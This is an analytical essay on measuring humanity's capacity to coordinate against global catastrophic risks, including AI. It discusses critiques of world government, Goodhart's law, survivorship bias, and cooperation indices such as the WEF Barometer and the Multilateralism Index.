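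The best reply is that slow adoption is a reason to do different institutional work. 80,000 Hours suggests that reformers can overcome resistance by showing decision makers that a technique serves goals they already have. It also thinks that getting past bureaucratic barriers plausibly matters more than inventing better techniques. If so, people who know how a particular agency operates would be more useful than people who design methods for agencies in general. The suggestion is sensible, but 80,000 Hours gives no success rate for it.

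Even willing institutions may be too slow for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Governments took two years to move from the Vienna treaty on ozone to the Montreal Protocol. Over two years, the length of task would grow about fiftyfold on the slower trend and nearly three hundredfold on the faster one. Longer tasks don't translate directly into greater danger, and nobody knows whether either trend will last. But rules negotiated with today's systems in mind could easily be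 out of date by the time governments agree on them.

One answer is to write rules that refer to test results instead of particular systems, so that the duties grow as the systems improve. Another is that developers could agree to slow down. If the doubling time rose from 4.2 months to 8.4, the growth over two years would be about sevenfold. Technical researchers would also benefit from the extra time, because an alignment method that takes three years to develop arrives just as late as a treaty that takes three years to negotiate. The objection therefore favours whatever people can finish in time, which may be engineering or an agreement between a few companies. It is strongest against founding large new international organisations, unless someone can make the existing process much faster.

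### Better coordination could bring dangers sooner

Human activity creates most of humanity's future problems, and people who cooperate well get more done. Christiano therefore thinks that better coordination, like making people more intelligent, helps them deal with problems but also speeds up the arrival of new ones. He thinks coordination has a better trade-off than some forms of cognitive enhancement, such as giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs about the world.

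The objection depends on how many extra dangers arrive. If humanity meets five serious dangers in a century and has a 90% chance of getting through each, its chance of getting through all five is about 59%. If better coordination raises the chance for each danger to 92% but also brings a sixth danger into the century, the overall chance rises slightly, to 61%. With a seventh danger, it falls to 56%. A modest improvement in coordination can therefore leave people less safe over a given period if it makes dangers arrive about a third faster.

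But counting dangers by the century may be misleading. If dangers come with particular technologies, humanity will eventually face the same ones at any pace. A 92% chance of getting through each of seven dangers is better than a 90% chance, because it raises the total chance from 48% to about 56%. Meeting the dangers early leaves people less time to prepare, and that loss could be serious if technical researchers would have used the time well.

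The natural reply is to choose carefully which kinds of coordination to improve. A trade agreement may speed up all research, including dangerous research, while an agreement to delay risky experiments slows the research of most concern. Christiano's point is a good reason to prefer the second kind of agreement, but a poor reason to avoid coordination altogether. He himself said that coordination would make people more likely to handle the challenges that arise.

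Critch accepted Christiano's ranking with the caveat that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters who each think there is an 80% chance that the other will stay will both stay, because each needs only a 75% chance, and they will catch the stag. If someone then tells them, correctly, that hunters like them stay only 70% of the time, both will go after hares and be worse off. Critch suggested that making beliefs more accurate might be worse than leaving them alone if it encourages people to defect. Publishing an accurate but low coordination score could therefore reduce coordination.

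### Competence can serve bad aims

An institution that gets better at pursuing its goals does more good only if the goals are good. Lizka Vaintrob (2021), in *Disentangling “improving institutional decision-making”*, distinguished two kinds of work. Value-neutral work, such as building forecasting tools that anyone can use, improves decisions without trying to change an institution's aims or choosing institutions because their aims are good. Value-oriented work either tries to improve the aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good. Vaintrob, then a visiting fellow at Rethink Priorities, disclaimed expertise in the field, but the distinction is useful.

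Vaintrob's rough model is a product:

benefit = value-alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value-alignment means how well an institution's aims fit the general good, and it can be negative. The good done by improving an institution's decisions depends on its value-alignment and on other factors, including its power. Suppose three equally powerful institutions have value-alignments of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.6. A tool that adds one point of decision quality to each of them does 0.3 points of good overall. If the third institution is three times as powerful as the others, the same tool does 0.9 points of harm, even though the average institution's value-alignment is still positive.

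One defence of value-neutral work that Vaintrob considers is that institutions exist to benefit someone and seldom set out to hurt anyone, and many add to economic growth while pursuing private aims. Vaintrob finds this plausible, but worries that a few harmful activities, such as factory farming and research that makes pathogens more dangerous, could outweigh the rest. Another defence is that well-meaning organisations will be the first to adopt better tools. Vaintrob doubts this, having seen harmful institutions that were efficient and quick to use new technology, and well-meaning ones that were slow. A reader replied that tools often spread through professional networks, so well-intentioned people could get them first even if the tools are free to everyone. Nobody in the discussion had data on which kinds of organisations adopt which tools.

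Vaintrob concludes that reformers should either choose institutions with good aims or choose methods that improve aims and competence together. Vaintrob read 80,000 Hours' assessment as value-neutral, but 80,000 Hours now includes some work on improving both, such as ways to make governments take account of future generations.

Coordination capacity has a partial defence that decision quality in general lacks, because it concerns shared dangers, and even a selfish company or a brutal government has reasons not to want everyone dead. Helping such actors avoid a nuclear war is good whatever else they want. But the same skills and channels have other uses. Companies that can negotiate a secret safety agreement and verify compliance can fix prices the same way, and a small group could use similar methods to plan a coup. AI tools for negotiation and monitoring might make this worse at first, because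 the people with the most computing power would gain the most from them. Outsiders who stand to lose from a conspiracy have a strong incentive to block it, but they can do so only if they can see it. This is a reason to favour open agreements, although some agreements on weapons and AI would be impossible without some secrecy.

Better evidence about adoption would settle part of this dispute, but not whose idea of the good should count. Vaintrob describes a survey in which 43 people commented on a proposed definition of the field that included making decisions more aligned with effective altruism. A large majority disliked that phrase. The most common worry was that it would put outsiders off, but several respondents raised an objection about legitimacy, which is unrelated to forecasting accuracy: they said reformers should help institutions pursue the institutions' own preferences.

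### Strong institutions could become tyrannies

Bryan Caplan thinks that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could lead to a greater danger, a totalitarian world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he put the chance at 5% that one will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that world government would make a totalitarian regime last longer. Such a regime survives only if its leaders can hand power to successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders see something of the outside world or it will fall dangerously behind its rivals, and what they see demoralises them. Under a world government there would be no outside world to see, so nothing would interrupt the succession. Caplan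 therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and any invention that helps solve the succession problem the great technological danger.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* argues that people can sometimes escape a bad national government by moving abroad, an option that a world government would remove. Cato also expects that voters, who already know little about national policy, would know even less about a global state's policies. Cato is a libertarian think tank that supports globalisation, so its objections don't rest on national pride.

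The loss of alternatives would matter even under a well-meaning government, because it could entrench a mistake. If one government imposes a policy on the whole world, and the policy has a 10% chance of turning out disastrously, there is a 10% chance that everyone suffers. If ten countries choose policies independently, each with the same chance of disaster, the chance that all ten fail is negligible, and the countries that fail can copy the others. But the chance that at least one fails is about 65%. Diversity therefore protects people when a country's mistakes stay within its borders, but adds to the danger when a single failure can kill everybody, as it might with an engineered pathogen. Much of the disagreement between Caplan and Bostrom is about which of these situations to expect.

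Caplan's 5% is easy to misuse because it is his overall probability of a lasting tyranny, not the probability that a world government would become one. The second probability must be higher if world government is the main route to lasting tyranny. If it were the only route, and a world government had a 20% chance of emerging in the period, the chance of that government becoming a lasting tyranny would be 25%. If it had a 50% chance of emerging, the figure would be 10%. No world government has ever existed, so these numbers can't be checked against past cases.

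People who agree on every probability could still disagree about whether to accept a world government that lowers existential risk but makes lasting tyranny more likely. Suppose that it would halve Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, a reduction of about 8 percentage points. Someone who considers lasting tyranny as bad as extinction should accept it only if it adds less than about 8 points to the chance of such a tyranny. For someone who considers tyranny twice as bad, because billions of people would have to live under it, the limit is about 4 points. For someone who considers it half as bad, because people might one day escape, the limit is nearly 17. A tyranny that never ended would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so Ord's figure may already include some of this risk.

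A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom discusses these costs, and objects to the essay's portrayal of his proposal as a cure for everything. The commenter quotes Bostrom as saying that surveillance and global governance would protect against many kinds of vulnerability, and that the strength of this reason for wanting them is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 1% chance of being true therefore has about a tenth as much reason to want such measures as someone who gives it 10%.

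The better answer to Caplan is that coordination doesn't require world government. The Montreal Protocol restricted a few chemicals and left each country free to govern itself as it chose in other respects. Under agreements like that, governments still have rivals, and unhappy citizens may still be able to move elsewhere. Cato also argues that the world can solve its problems without a global state, which is close to what supporters of treaties believe. Anyone who shares Caplan's fear can therefore support narrow agreements with limited powers while opposing institutions that could expand their own authority.

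This answer gets weaker as the danger gets worse. If anybody could make a nuclear explosion in a kitchen, a single country's refusal to allow inspections might lead to the destruction of the others, so the treaty would have to bind every country, removing the exits that Caplan and Cato want to preserve. A treaty can leave plenty of room for dissent when it deals with most dangers, but with the worst ones Bostrom imagines, people might have to choose between risking tyranny and risking destruction.

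### What could change people's minds

Researchers could test several of these objections. When a safety method becomes cheaper, they could check whether companies release safer systems or just release systems earlier, which would bear on the dispute between Christiano and Critch. That would require access to companies' internal plans, or at least independent tests before and after the change. Researchers could also offer a forecasting method to randomly chosen public agencies, then check five years later how many still use it and whether their decisions are better. Recording who takes up new tools first would help with Vaintrob's question about good and bad aims.

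Historical evidence is less helpful for judging the risk of tyranny. Researchers could test part of Caplan's mechanism by studying whether closed dictatorships have handed over power more smoothly than ones whose elites travel abroad. But a few decades of data on national regimes can't establish how a global one would behave over a thousand years. And no study can determine how much liberty is worth giving up for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, or whether a government should pursue the interests of its citizens or of everyone who will ever live.

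Even the questions that evidence could answer require a way to tell whether coordination capacity has changed. An experiment on public agencies would have to define what counts as a better decision before the outcomes were known. Otherwise an agency could look competent because it was lucky, and a funder could spend years supporting the wrong reform.

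## What must a measure of coordination capacity get right?

People can't observe coordination capacity directly, so they have to infer it from signs. In *How good is humanity at coordination?*, Buck (2020) asked what the history of nuclear weapons reveals about human competence. In the comments, Vaniver compared this competence to skill at poker. Someone who won last week may just have been lucky. Calling them a good player means claiming that something about them caused the win and will cause more wins.

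Telling skill from luck takes a long record. Suppose a good player wins 55% of games and an average player wins 50%. The average player still has about an 18% chance of winning at least 55% of 100 games. Over 400 games, that chance falls to about 3%. Governments may face only a handful of comparable emergencies in a century, so nobody can measure their capacity from wins and losses alone.

A measure therefore has to rely on other signs. Some are effects of capacity. For example, health agencies that work well together will probably share samples quickly and answer each other's requests. These signs should rise and fall together, and averaging them helps because their random errors partly cancel out. Budgets and legal powers are causes of capacity, and they may move in opposite directions, as when a government cuts an agency's staff while giving it new powers. Averaging these causes means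 little without a theory of how they combine.

### Validity, comparability and prediction

Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what its users claim it measures. A count of treaties has low validity as a measure of capacity if governments can triple it by splitting one agreement into three. A survey of laboratories, trained staff and emergency plans might mostly measure wealth. To check this, researchers could compare equally rich countries that have very different records of working with their neighbours. If the survey gives them all the same score, it is probably measuring wealth rather than coordination capacity.

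Scores also have to mean the same thing from year to year. Suppose an index averages four indicators, at 80, 70, 60 and 30, for a score of 60. The next year nobody collects data for the last indicator, and the compilers average the other three. The score rises to 70 although nothing has changed. Compilers can avoid this by recalculating earlier years whenever they change their method. It's harder to deal with an indicator whose meaning changes under the same name. A count of meetings between ministers, for example, meant something different before video calls made meetings easier to hold.

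A good measure should also predict performance. Researchers need scores from before an emergency, since anyone who grades a country afterwards already knows how it did. They should also check whether the score predicts better than a simple measure such as income per person. Suppose five emergencies each strike two countries, and the country with the higher score copes better every time. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time, so this result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

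Success in ordinary emergencies may not carry over to the worst ones. In Buck's post, an imagined optimist thinks people do better when the stakes are high. Buck replies that people don't seem to have handled nuclear weapons noticeably better than less important problems. If the optimist is right, a score that predicts the response to floods and ordinary epidemics will underestimate how well people would respond to an existential risk. The score could also overestimate their response, because an existential risk may be much harder to deal with than a flood.

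### Goodhart's law

A measure can pass all these tests and still fail once people have a reason to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, trace this idea to Goodhart's remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for control purposes.

*What is Goodhart's law?*, an explanatory page, describes what can happen when an authority allocates money to school districts by test scores. Teachers have an incentive to "teach to the test", and the scores may stop being a good measure of what pupils know. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that careless use of metrics can also distort the system itself and undermine its original goal. In a school, practising the test format takes time away from teaching the subject. Something similar could happen if a foreign ministry's budget depended on how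 many treaties it signed. Its diplomats would have reason to spend their time on easy treaties instead of useful ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2018) lists four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a coordination score.

Regressional failure happens because picking the highest scorers also selects for errors that inflate scores. If errors vary as much as real capacity does, and both follow a bell curve, a country that scores 20 points above average has a real capacity about 10 points above average. A funder who rewards the top scorers will probably see their scores fall the next year, even if their capacity hasn't changed.

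Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the normal range breaks down outside it. Sharing more data helps agencies detect outbreaks until they receive more than their analysts can read. Causal failure happens when people try to raise capacity by increasing something that accompanies it but doesn't produce it. Governments that trust each other may hold many meetings, but paying for extra meetings won't necessarily build trust. Adversarial failure happens when someone deliberately manipulates the measure. If a government knows which six laboratories inspectors will visit, it can repair those six and neglect the rest.

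Inspectors can choose laboratories at random, and compilers can keep some indicators secret or replace them often, but replacing indicators makes scores harder to compare over time. One compromise is to publish a fixed set of indicators every year and keep a second set private. If the public score rises for several years and the private one doesn't, people are probably trying to raise the score instead of improving capacity. Not tying money or prestige to the score also helps, although governments will care about any ranking that newspapers report.

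### Combining the stages

Coordination capacity has four stages, and a single score has to combine them somehow. Suppose researchers score a group of countries from 0 to 1 at each stage, in two successive years:

| | Year one | Year two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Agreement | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Implementation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Verification | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.60 | 0.60 |
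| **Minimum** | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A measure can combine the four scores by taking their mean, their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) or their minimum. Depending on the method, measured capacity can rise by a sixth, stay the same or fall by two-thirds on the same data.

The mean is right when the parts can substitute for each other at a fixed rate. If four governments pay into a fund for vaccines, an extra million from one makes up for a missing million from another, so only the total matters. The stages of coordination can seldom substitute for each other this way. Better detection can't make up for an inspectorate that has stopped working, because governments that know about a danger can still cheat on the agreement to deal with it.

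The geometric mean is right if each score is the probability of getting through that stage, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of getting through all four is then the product of the scores, which is about 13% in both years. The geometric mean rises and falls with this product, so it correctly shows no change.

The minimum score is the right measure when failure at any one stage means failure overall. Suppose each stage's score is the difficulty of the hardest problem it can handle. In year two, the countries could detect and agree on problems up to a difficulty of 0.9, but they could verify agreements only on problems up to 0.2, so they would fail at anything harder than 0.2. Their capacity would have fallen by two-thirds even though their mean score rose.

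Institutions can more plausibly substitute for one another within a stage than between stages. If three independent surveillance networks each have a 50% chance of spotting a new disease, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5%. Even the mean, 50%, is too low here because one success is enough. A sensible index might therefore score a stage higher when it has backups, then combine the stage scores using a geometric mean or a minimum.

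Neither of those rules is safe to apply mechanically. A score of 0.6 from a questionnaire isn't a 60% probability, so multiplying four such scores doesn't give the probability of anything. Taking the minimum is very sensitive to measurement error. If all four stages have a true score of 0.6, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score will be about 0.5 on average, making the country look weaker than it is.

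Weights can also determine whether the score rises or falls. If verification counted for half of the mean and the other stages shared the rest equally, the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.53 instead of rising to 0.70. Many indices nevertheless use averages, including the World Economic Forum's Global Cooperation Barometer. Anyone who publishes an average should also publish the separate scores, so that readers can see a collapse in verification and choose their own rule for combining the scores.

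### Capacity compared with difficulty

Dagon, another commenter on Buck's post, thinks humanity is amazing at coordination because he uses dozens of things every day that he couldn't make himself. Vaniver replied that the right standard might be whether people reach some absolute threshold, such as wearing masks during a respiratory pandemic, rather than whether they beat other species. Both can be right, because humans could coordinate better than any other species and still not well enough to survive.

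The threshold can also move. Suppose inspectors can visit 100 of the 120 factories that might be making a banned chemical, and a visit always exposes a cheat. The chance of catching a cheat is then 83%. A few years later the inspectors can visit 150 factories, so an index of inspections would be up by half. But if the industry has grown to 300 factories, the chance of catching a cheat has fallen to 50%.

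This could destroy the agreement. In the earlier example of two countries making a harmful chemical, restraint was the better choice if the probability of catching a cheat, multiplied by the penalty, was greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the product was 1.25 when there were 120 factories and is 0.75 now that there are 300. Cheating is now the better choice, even though the inspectorate is larger than ever.

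A measure therefore needs an estimate of difficulty as well as capacity. For inspections this is easy, since the number of factories is a reasonable guide. For most long-run risks it's much harder, because nobody knows how much agreement or monitoring a future technology will require. People disagree, for example, about whether coordination over AI gets harder with time. Researchers can still publish what they know, such as how many sites need inspection or how long a response would take compared with how fast the danger would spread.

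### How much does survival prove?

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked why human coordination ability seems to be within an order of magnitude of what AI safety requires. It could have been far greater or far smaller, so the match looks like a coincidence that needs explaining. But the comparison only makes sense if both quantities can be measured on one scale, which nobody has shown. At least one reader disagreed that the two are close and thought people would ultimately need much better coordination.

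Another reader offered a toy model in which a risk of random difficulty arrives every year, and humanity survives if its capacity is greater than the difficulty. If capacity were very low, an earlier risk would have killed everyone and nobody would be asking the question, while if it were very high, there would have been no frightening near misses. The people who ask therefore probably have a capacity not far above the hardest risks they have met, and the risks that worry them are probably close to the limit of what they can handle.

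A different reply pointed out that humans themselves create the risk from AI. A species that couldn't coordinate at all could never build AI, so it would never face the problem. This explains why capacity isn't far too low, but not why it isn't far higher than necessary.

The toy model also gives a way to work out how much survival proves. Its author suggested that difficulty might follow a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These are the chances of survival for four levels of capacity, if they stay fixed for 80 years, roughly the time since the first nuclear weapons:

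| Capacity | Chance of failure each year | Chance of surviving 80 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 99.7% |

Survival so far practically rules out a capacity of 1 and counts against 2. But it hardly helps anyone choose between 3 and 4, since people would probably have survived with either. The model's author thought a capacity in the low single digits would probably have been fatal by now, but over 80 years that is true of 1 and 2, not of 3. The difference between 3 and 4 matters a great deal for the future, because the chance of disaster over the next 80 years is about 10% with a capacity of 3 and about 0.25% with a capacity of 4.

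Near misses are more informative. In this model, the hardest risk in 80 years typically has a difficulty of about 2.4. People with a capacity of 4 would survive it easily, while those with 2.5 would only just survive. If the near misses of the Cold War were as close as they sound, they are evidence for the lower capacity.

The model also assumes that risks don't get harder over time. If new technology raised the average difficulty by 1, people with a capacity of 3 would have only a 16% chance of surviving the next 80 years, even if their institutions worked as well as before. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes the related point that the underlying risk isn't constant over long periods.

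Some writers go further and argue that survival is no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could live to see.

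Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. His main example is a planet where a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption has some chance of killing everyone. Suppose, as Ćirković and colleagues did, that the chance of an eruption is 1/2 and the chance of surviving one is 1/10. Survivors would typically find that only 1 generation in 11 had seen an eruption, so the true rate would be 5.5 times the rate in their records.

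Thomas argues that survivors need not raise their estimates to correct for survivorship bias, because long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose the survivors look back on 11 generations, find one eruption, and ask whether the true rate is 1/2 or 1/11. If they treat their survival as given, their records favour 1/2 by about 4 to 1. But a planet with the lower rate was about 280 times as likely to survive 11 generations. Together, the records and the survival favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

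Thomas adds that a Martian who studied the Earth's records would have almost the same evidence as the people living there. The Martian could have found that life on Earth had ended and the inhabitants couldn't, but Thomas thinks this is no reason for their estimates of the risk to differ. His argument depends partly on disputed views about how people should reason from facts about who they are. Still, it's a strong reply to the claim that survivors have no evidence, because it includes a calculation of how much they have.

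In the discussion of Buck's post, Rohin Shah made a more practical reply to the survivorship worry. An accident that killed 10% of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, and no human-made danger has killed that many. He gives the Second World War, which killed about 2%, as the strongest counterexample to optimism. He acknowledges that his point is weaker if the worst dangers tend to kill either everyone or hardly anyone.

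So past survival is weak evidence of high capacity mainly because the record is short and the risks may be changing, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow. Survivorship bias is a more ordinary problem in studying institutions. *The Darwinian Trap*, a series of posts summarising a book on evolution and existential risk, suggests that it may make cooperation look easier than it is. Thomas uses an example about diet to explain when this bias arises. If a researcher seeks out 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy, but they would be good evidence if he had picked the same people at random when they were young. Researchers who want to know what makes treaties last should likewise follow treaties from the year they were signed, including the ones that later collapsed.

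People can look at how institutions behaved as well as whether everyone survived. Buck would have given perhaps a 30% chance that no nuclear weapons would be fired in the 50 years after 1945. If an optimist had said 90%, the peaceful outcome favours the optimist by 3 to 1. But Buck thinks an optimist would have given only a 5% chance to various reckless acts that Buck would have put at 30%. One example is the "dead hand", a Soviet system for retaliating even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Each such act favours Buck by 6 to 1, so even one outweighs the peaceful outcome.

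Davidmanheim disagreed with Buck about the rest of the record, citing arms control treaties, international inspections, South Africa and several former Soviet republics giving up their nuclear weapons, and Libya abandoning its attempt to build them. Buck's pessimism would have made these successes look unlikely, so Buck would have lost some of the bets too. As Davidmanheim admitted, everyone in this argument was guessing in hindsight what odds they would have given. Researchers could do better by writing down now how likely they think particular agreements, violations and near misses are over the next ten years.

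## What do the general indices of global cooperation measure?

Several organisations publish general measures of cooperation or of the quality of government. One is a United Nations survey with direct questions about how ready the world's institutions are for global dangers. The others mostly track things like trade, aid, treaties and confidence in national governments. They are useful for judging long-run risks only if those things are connected to coordination capacity and the compilers combine them sensibly.

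### How a large fall disappears into an average

The *Global Cooperation Barometer 2026*, published by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey & Company in January 2026, combines 41 metrics for 2012 to 2024 in five pillars: trade and investment, technology, climate and nature, health, and peace and security. It sets each metric to 1 in 2020 and inverts some of them so that a rise is always an improvement. It sorts the metrics into cooperative actions, such as giving aid, and outcomes, such as life expectancy. Each pillar's score is the average of its action average and its outcome average, and the overall score is the average of the five pillar scores.

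By this method, overall cooperation was largely unchanged in 2024. Yet peacekeeping, multilateral resolutions and health aid had each fallen by more than 20% since 2019. The weights show how both can be true. Each pillar counts for a fifth of the overall score, so its action metrics together count for a tenth. Health has four action metrics, which gives health aid a weight of 1/40. Peace and security has three, which gives peacekeeping and Security Council resolutions 1/30 each. If all three metrics fell by exactly 20% and nothing else changed, the overall score would fall by only:

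0.20 × (1/40 + 1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 1.8%

A gain in one metric can cancel a loss in another. The World Economic Forum reports that finance for cutting emissions had roughly doubled from its pre-pandemic level by 2024. This metric has a weight of 1/50, so doubling it would add about 2% to the overall score. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the compilers measure this finance as a share of GDP. The total includes money that countries spend at home, so a government that pays for its own solar farms can raise the score for global cooperation. The price of a lithium-ion battery, an outcome metric in the technology pillar, has the same weight as Security Council resolutions.

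A different kind of average would hardly help. With a geometric mean, the three falls would lower the score by 2.0% instead of 1.8%, because three metrics out of 41 have little influence on any average. But the compilers also publish the pillars and metrics separately, and report in their summary that the metrics tied to multilateralism weakened most. They also plot an average of five such metrics: foreign aid, health aid, countries' scores under the International Health Regulations, and the two on peacekeeping and resolutions. These five make up about 13% of the overall score. Someone who cares about global catastrophes should give them more weight than the overall score.

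The peace pillar's three action metrics are the number of conflicts, peace operations per conflict and Security Council resolutions per conflict. *Participation in the multilateral system remains high as performance drops* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2024) counts 55 armed conflicts in 2022, up from 39 in 2013. Had the Council passed the same number of resolutions in both years, resolutions per conflict would still have fallen by 29%. Dividing by conflicts is a reasonable way to compare capacity with difficulty, but a 20% fall in either ratio doesn't show that governments did 20% less.

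### Would trade or life expectancy reveal capacity?

Trade could contribute to coordination capacity, because countries that trade heavily have more to lose if relations break down. But the total volume of trade doesn't show who is trading with whom. Suppose the world consists of two blocs, with 60 units of trade inside the blocs and 40 between them. If these figures change to 80 and 20, total trade is still 100, but the blocs have much less reason to cooperate with each other.

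The World Economic Forum cites McKinsey's finding that the average geopolitical distance of goods trade, a measure of how far apart trading partners are politically, fell by about 7% between 2017 and 2024. The Forum interprets this as cooperation moving to smaller and more flexible groups of countries. Such groups may be enough for a power grid in South-East Asia, but they are much less reassuring when any one country can endanger all the others, because the countries outside the group then matter as much as those inside it.

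Some trade also grows because countries are competing. Trade in computer hardware rose in 2024 as countries invested in AI, and the Forum attributes part of the investment in digital infrastructure to a race for advantage in AI. A race to build a dangerous technology could therefore raise the score for technological cooperation. Trade in health goods rose too, most visibly because of demand for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, but this is weak evidence of whether governments would share vaccines in a pandemic.

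Trithart (2024) writes in *Multilateralism Index 2024* that the Covid-19 pandemic led many countries to restrict trade, for example through export controls. Trade soon recovered, and in 2021 it was a larger share of world GDP than before the pandemic. An annual trade figure can therefore be high soon after countries have failed to supply each other in an emergency.

Life expectancy is an even weaker guide. Suppose good coordination cut the yearly chance of a terrible pandemic from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, a badly coordinated world would still have an 82% chance of avoiding one, compared with 90% for a well-coordinated world, so life expectancy would usually look the same in both.

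The Barometer also responds slowly to changes in cooperation. In 2024 health aid fell by 6%, to $50 billion, but the health pillar held steady because every health outcome in the Barometer improved. The World Economic Forum warns that outcomes often lag well behind their causes, and that these gains may partly be a rebound from the pandemic. It expects health aid to have fallen by another $11 billion in 2025. If these cuts eventually worsen health outcomes, the score will fall years after the cuts were made.

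### Taking part and getting results

States can take part in more institutions while achieving less through them, so a useful index should report participation and performance separately. The Multilateralism Index, published by the International Peace Institute and the Institute for Economics & Peace, does this. Its 2024 edition, which appears to be the latest, compares 2013 with 2023. It has nine indicators in each of five domains: peace and security, human rights, climate action, public health and trade. In each domain, three indicators concern participation, four performance, and two the inclusion of women and non-governmental organisations. All indicators are scaled from 0 to 100 and averaged with equal weights.

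Participation rose in every domain except trade, while performance fell in all five. Trithart, the main author, concludes that states remain engaged but now cooperate less and compete more over what the system should become. On this view, a government may join a body to obstruct it.

Most of the main criticisms of the index come from Trithart himself. Two-thirds of the participation indicators concern membership of agreements or voluntary funding. States can ratify a treaty without obeying it, and there is little objective data on compliance. Donors increasingly earmark their voluntary contributions, which lets them control how the UN spends the money and makes the funding less multilateral than it looks. Funding can also grow more slowly than needs. In 2023, donors gave the second-highest amount of humanitarian funding ever, but the gap between funding and needs was the largest on record.

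The performance scores reflect much besides the work of institutions. In public health, they include life expectancy, vaccine coverage and the share of births attended by skilled staff, all of which depend heavily on what countries do at home. In peace and security, they include the number and lethality of conflicts. The scores could therefore fall even if institutions worked as well as before, and Trithart suggests that some crises may be outstripping the system's ability to respond.

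Scores out of 100 can also mislead. Where an indicator has no natural limits, the compilers scale it between its lowest and highest values since 2000. A score of 100 then means the best result in about two decades, which may be far below what a serious danger would require. An indicator that has only moved between 80 and 82 also gets the same range of scores as one that has moved between 10 and 90.

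For some indicators, it isn't clear whether a rise is good or bad. Members of the Security Council cast 40 vetoes in the 2010s, up from 16 in the previous decade, and the index treats more vetoes as a sign of worse performance. That is reasonable as long as governments keep proposing resolutions, but if they stop because they expect a veto, the number of vetoes will fall while the Council gets less useful. The index treats requests for consultations at the World Trade Organization, the first step in a formal dispute, as a form of participation. There were only six in 2023. Readers need to know the history to tell whether requests fell because countries were obeying the rules or, as Trithart argues, because the appeals process collapsed after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

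When it measures treaty membership, the Multilateralism Index weights countries by their power, using military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, and total and urban population. Its score therefore drops sharply if a great power leaves a treaty. *Countries’ Support for UN-Based Multilateralism* (2026), from the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), scores individual states and finds an average of 65 out of 100. If one of the 193 UN members dropped from 65 to zero, that average would fall by only about a third of a point, even if it were the United States or China.

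Neither approach suits every danger. Weighting countries by power makes sense for a treaty on emissions, because large economies produce most of them. For engineered pathogens, a small country with one careless laboratory could matter as much as a large country. A better weighting would reflect how much harm each country could do by staying out of an agreement, so it would have to vary by danger.

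### Asking people how prepared the world is

The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report* comes closest to asking about coordination capacity directly. Between February and May 2024, the UN surveyed officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups about 28 global risks, and it kept 1,111 responses from 136 countries. Respondents rated multilateral institutions from 1 to 7 on three abilities: identifying a risk before it became a serious threat, reducing its likelihood, and mitigating the harm if it happened. The preparedness score is the mean of the three ratings. These are the scores for all risks together and for five in particular:

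| | Identification | Reduction | Mitigation | Preparedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Inaction on climate change | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technology | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Respondents to the UN's survey thought institutions were better at noticing dangers than at responding to them. When asked what stood in the way, they most often chose weak governance or coordination, followed by a lack of political consensus, while inadequate data came fifth. These answers suggest that they see agreement and implementation as bigger obstacles than detection.

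Averaging the scores loses some of this detail. Pandemics and weapons of mass destruction both score 4.2, but respondents rated institutions better at identifying the risk from weapons than the risk from pandemics, and worse at mitigating its effects. The mitigation score is also the least relevant for existential risks, since recovery from human extinction is impossible.

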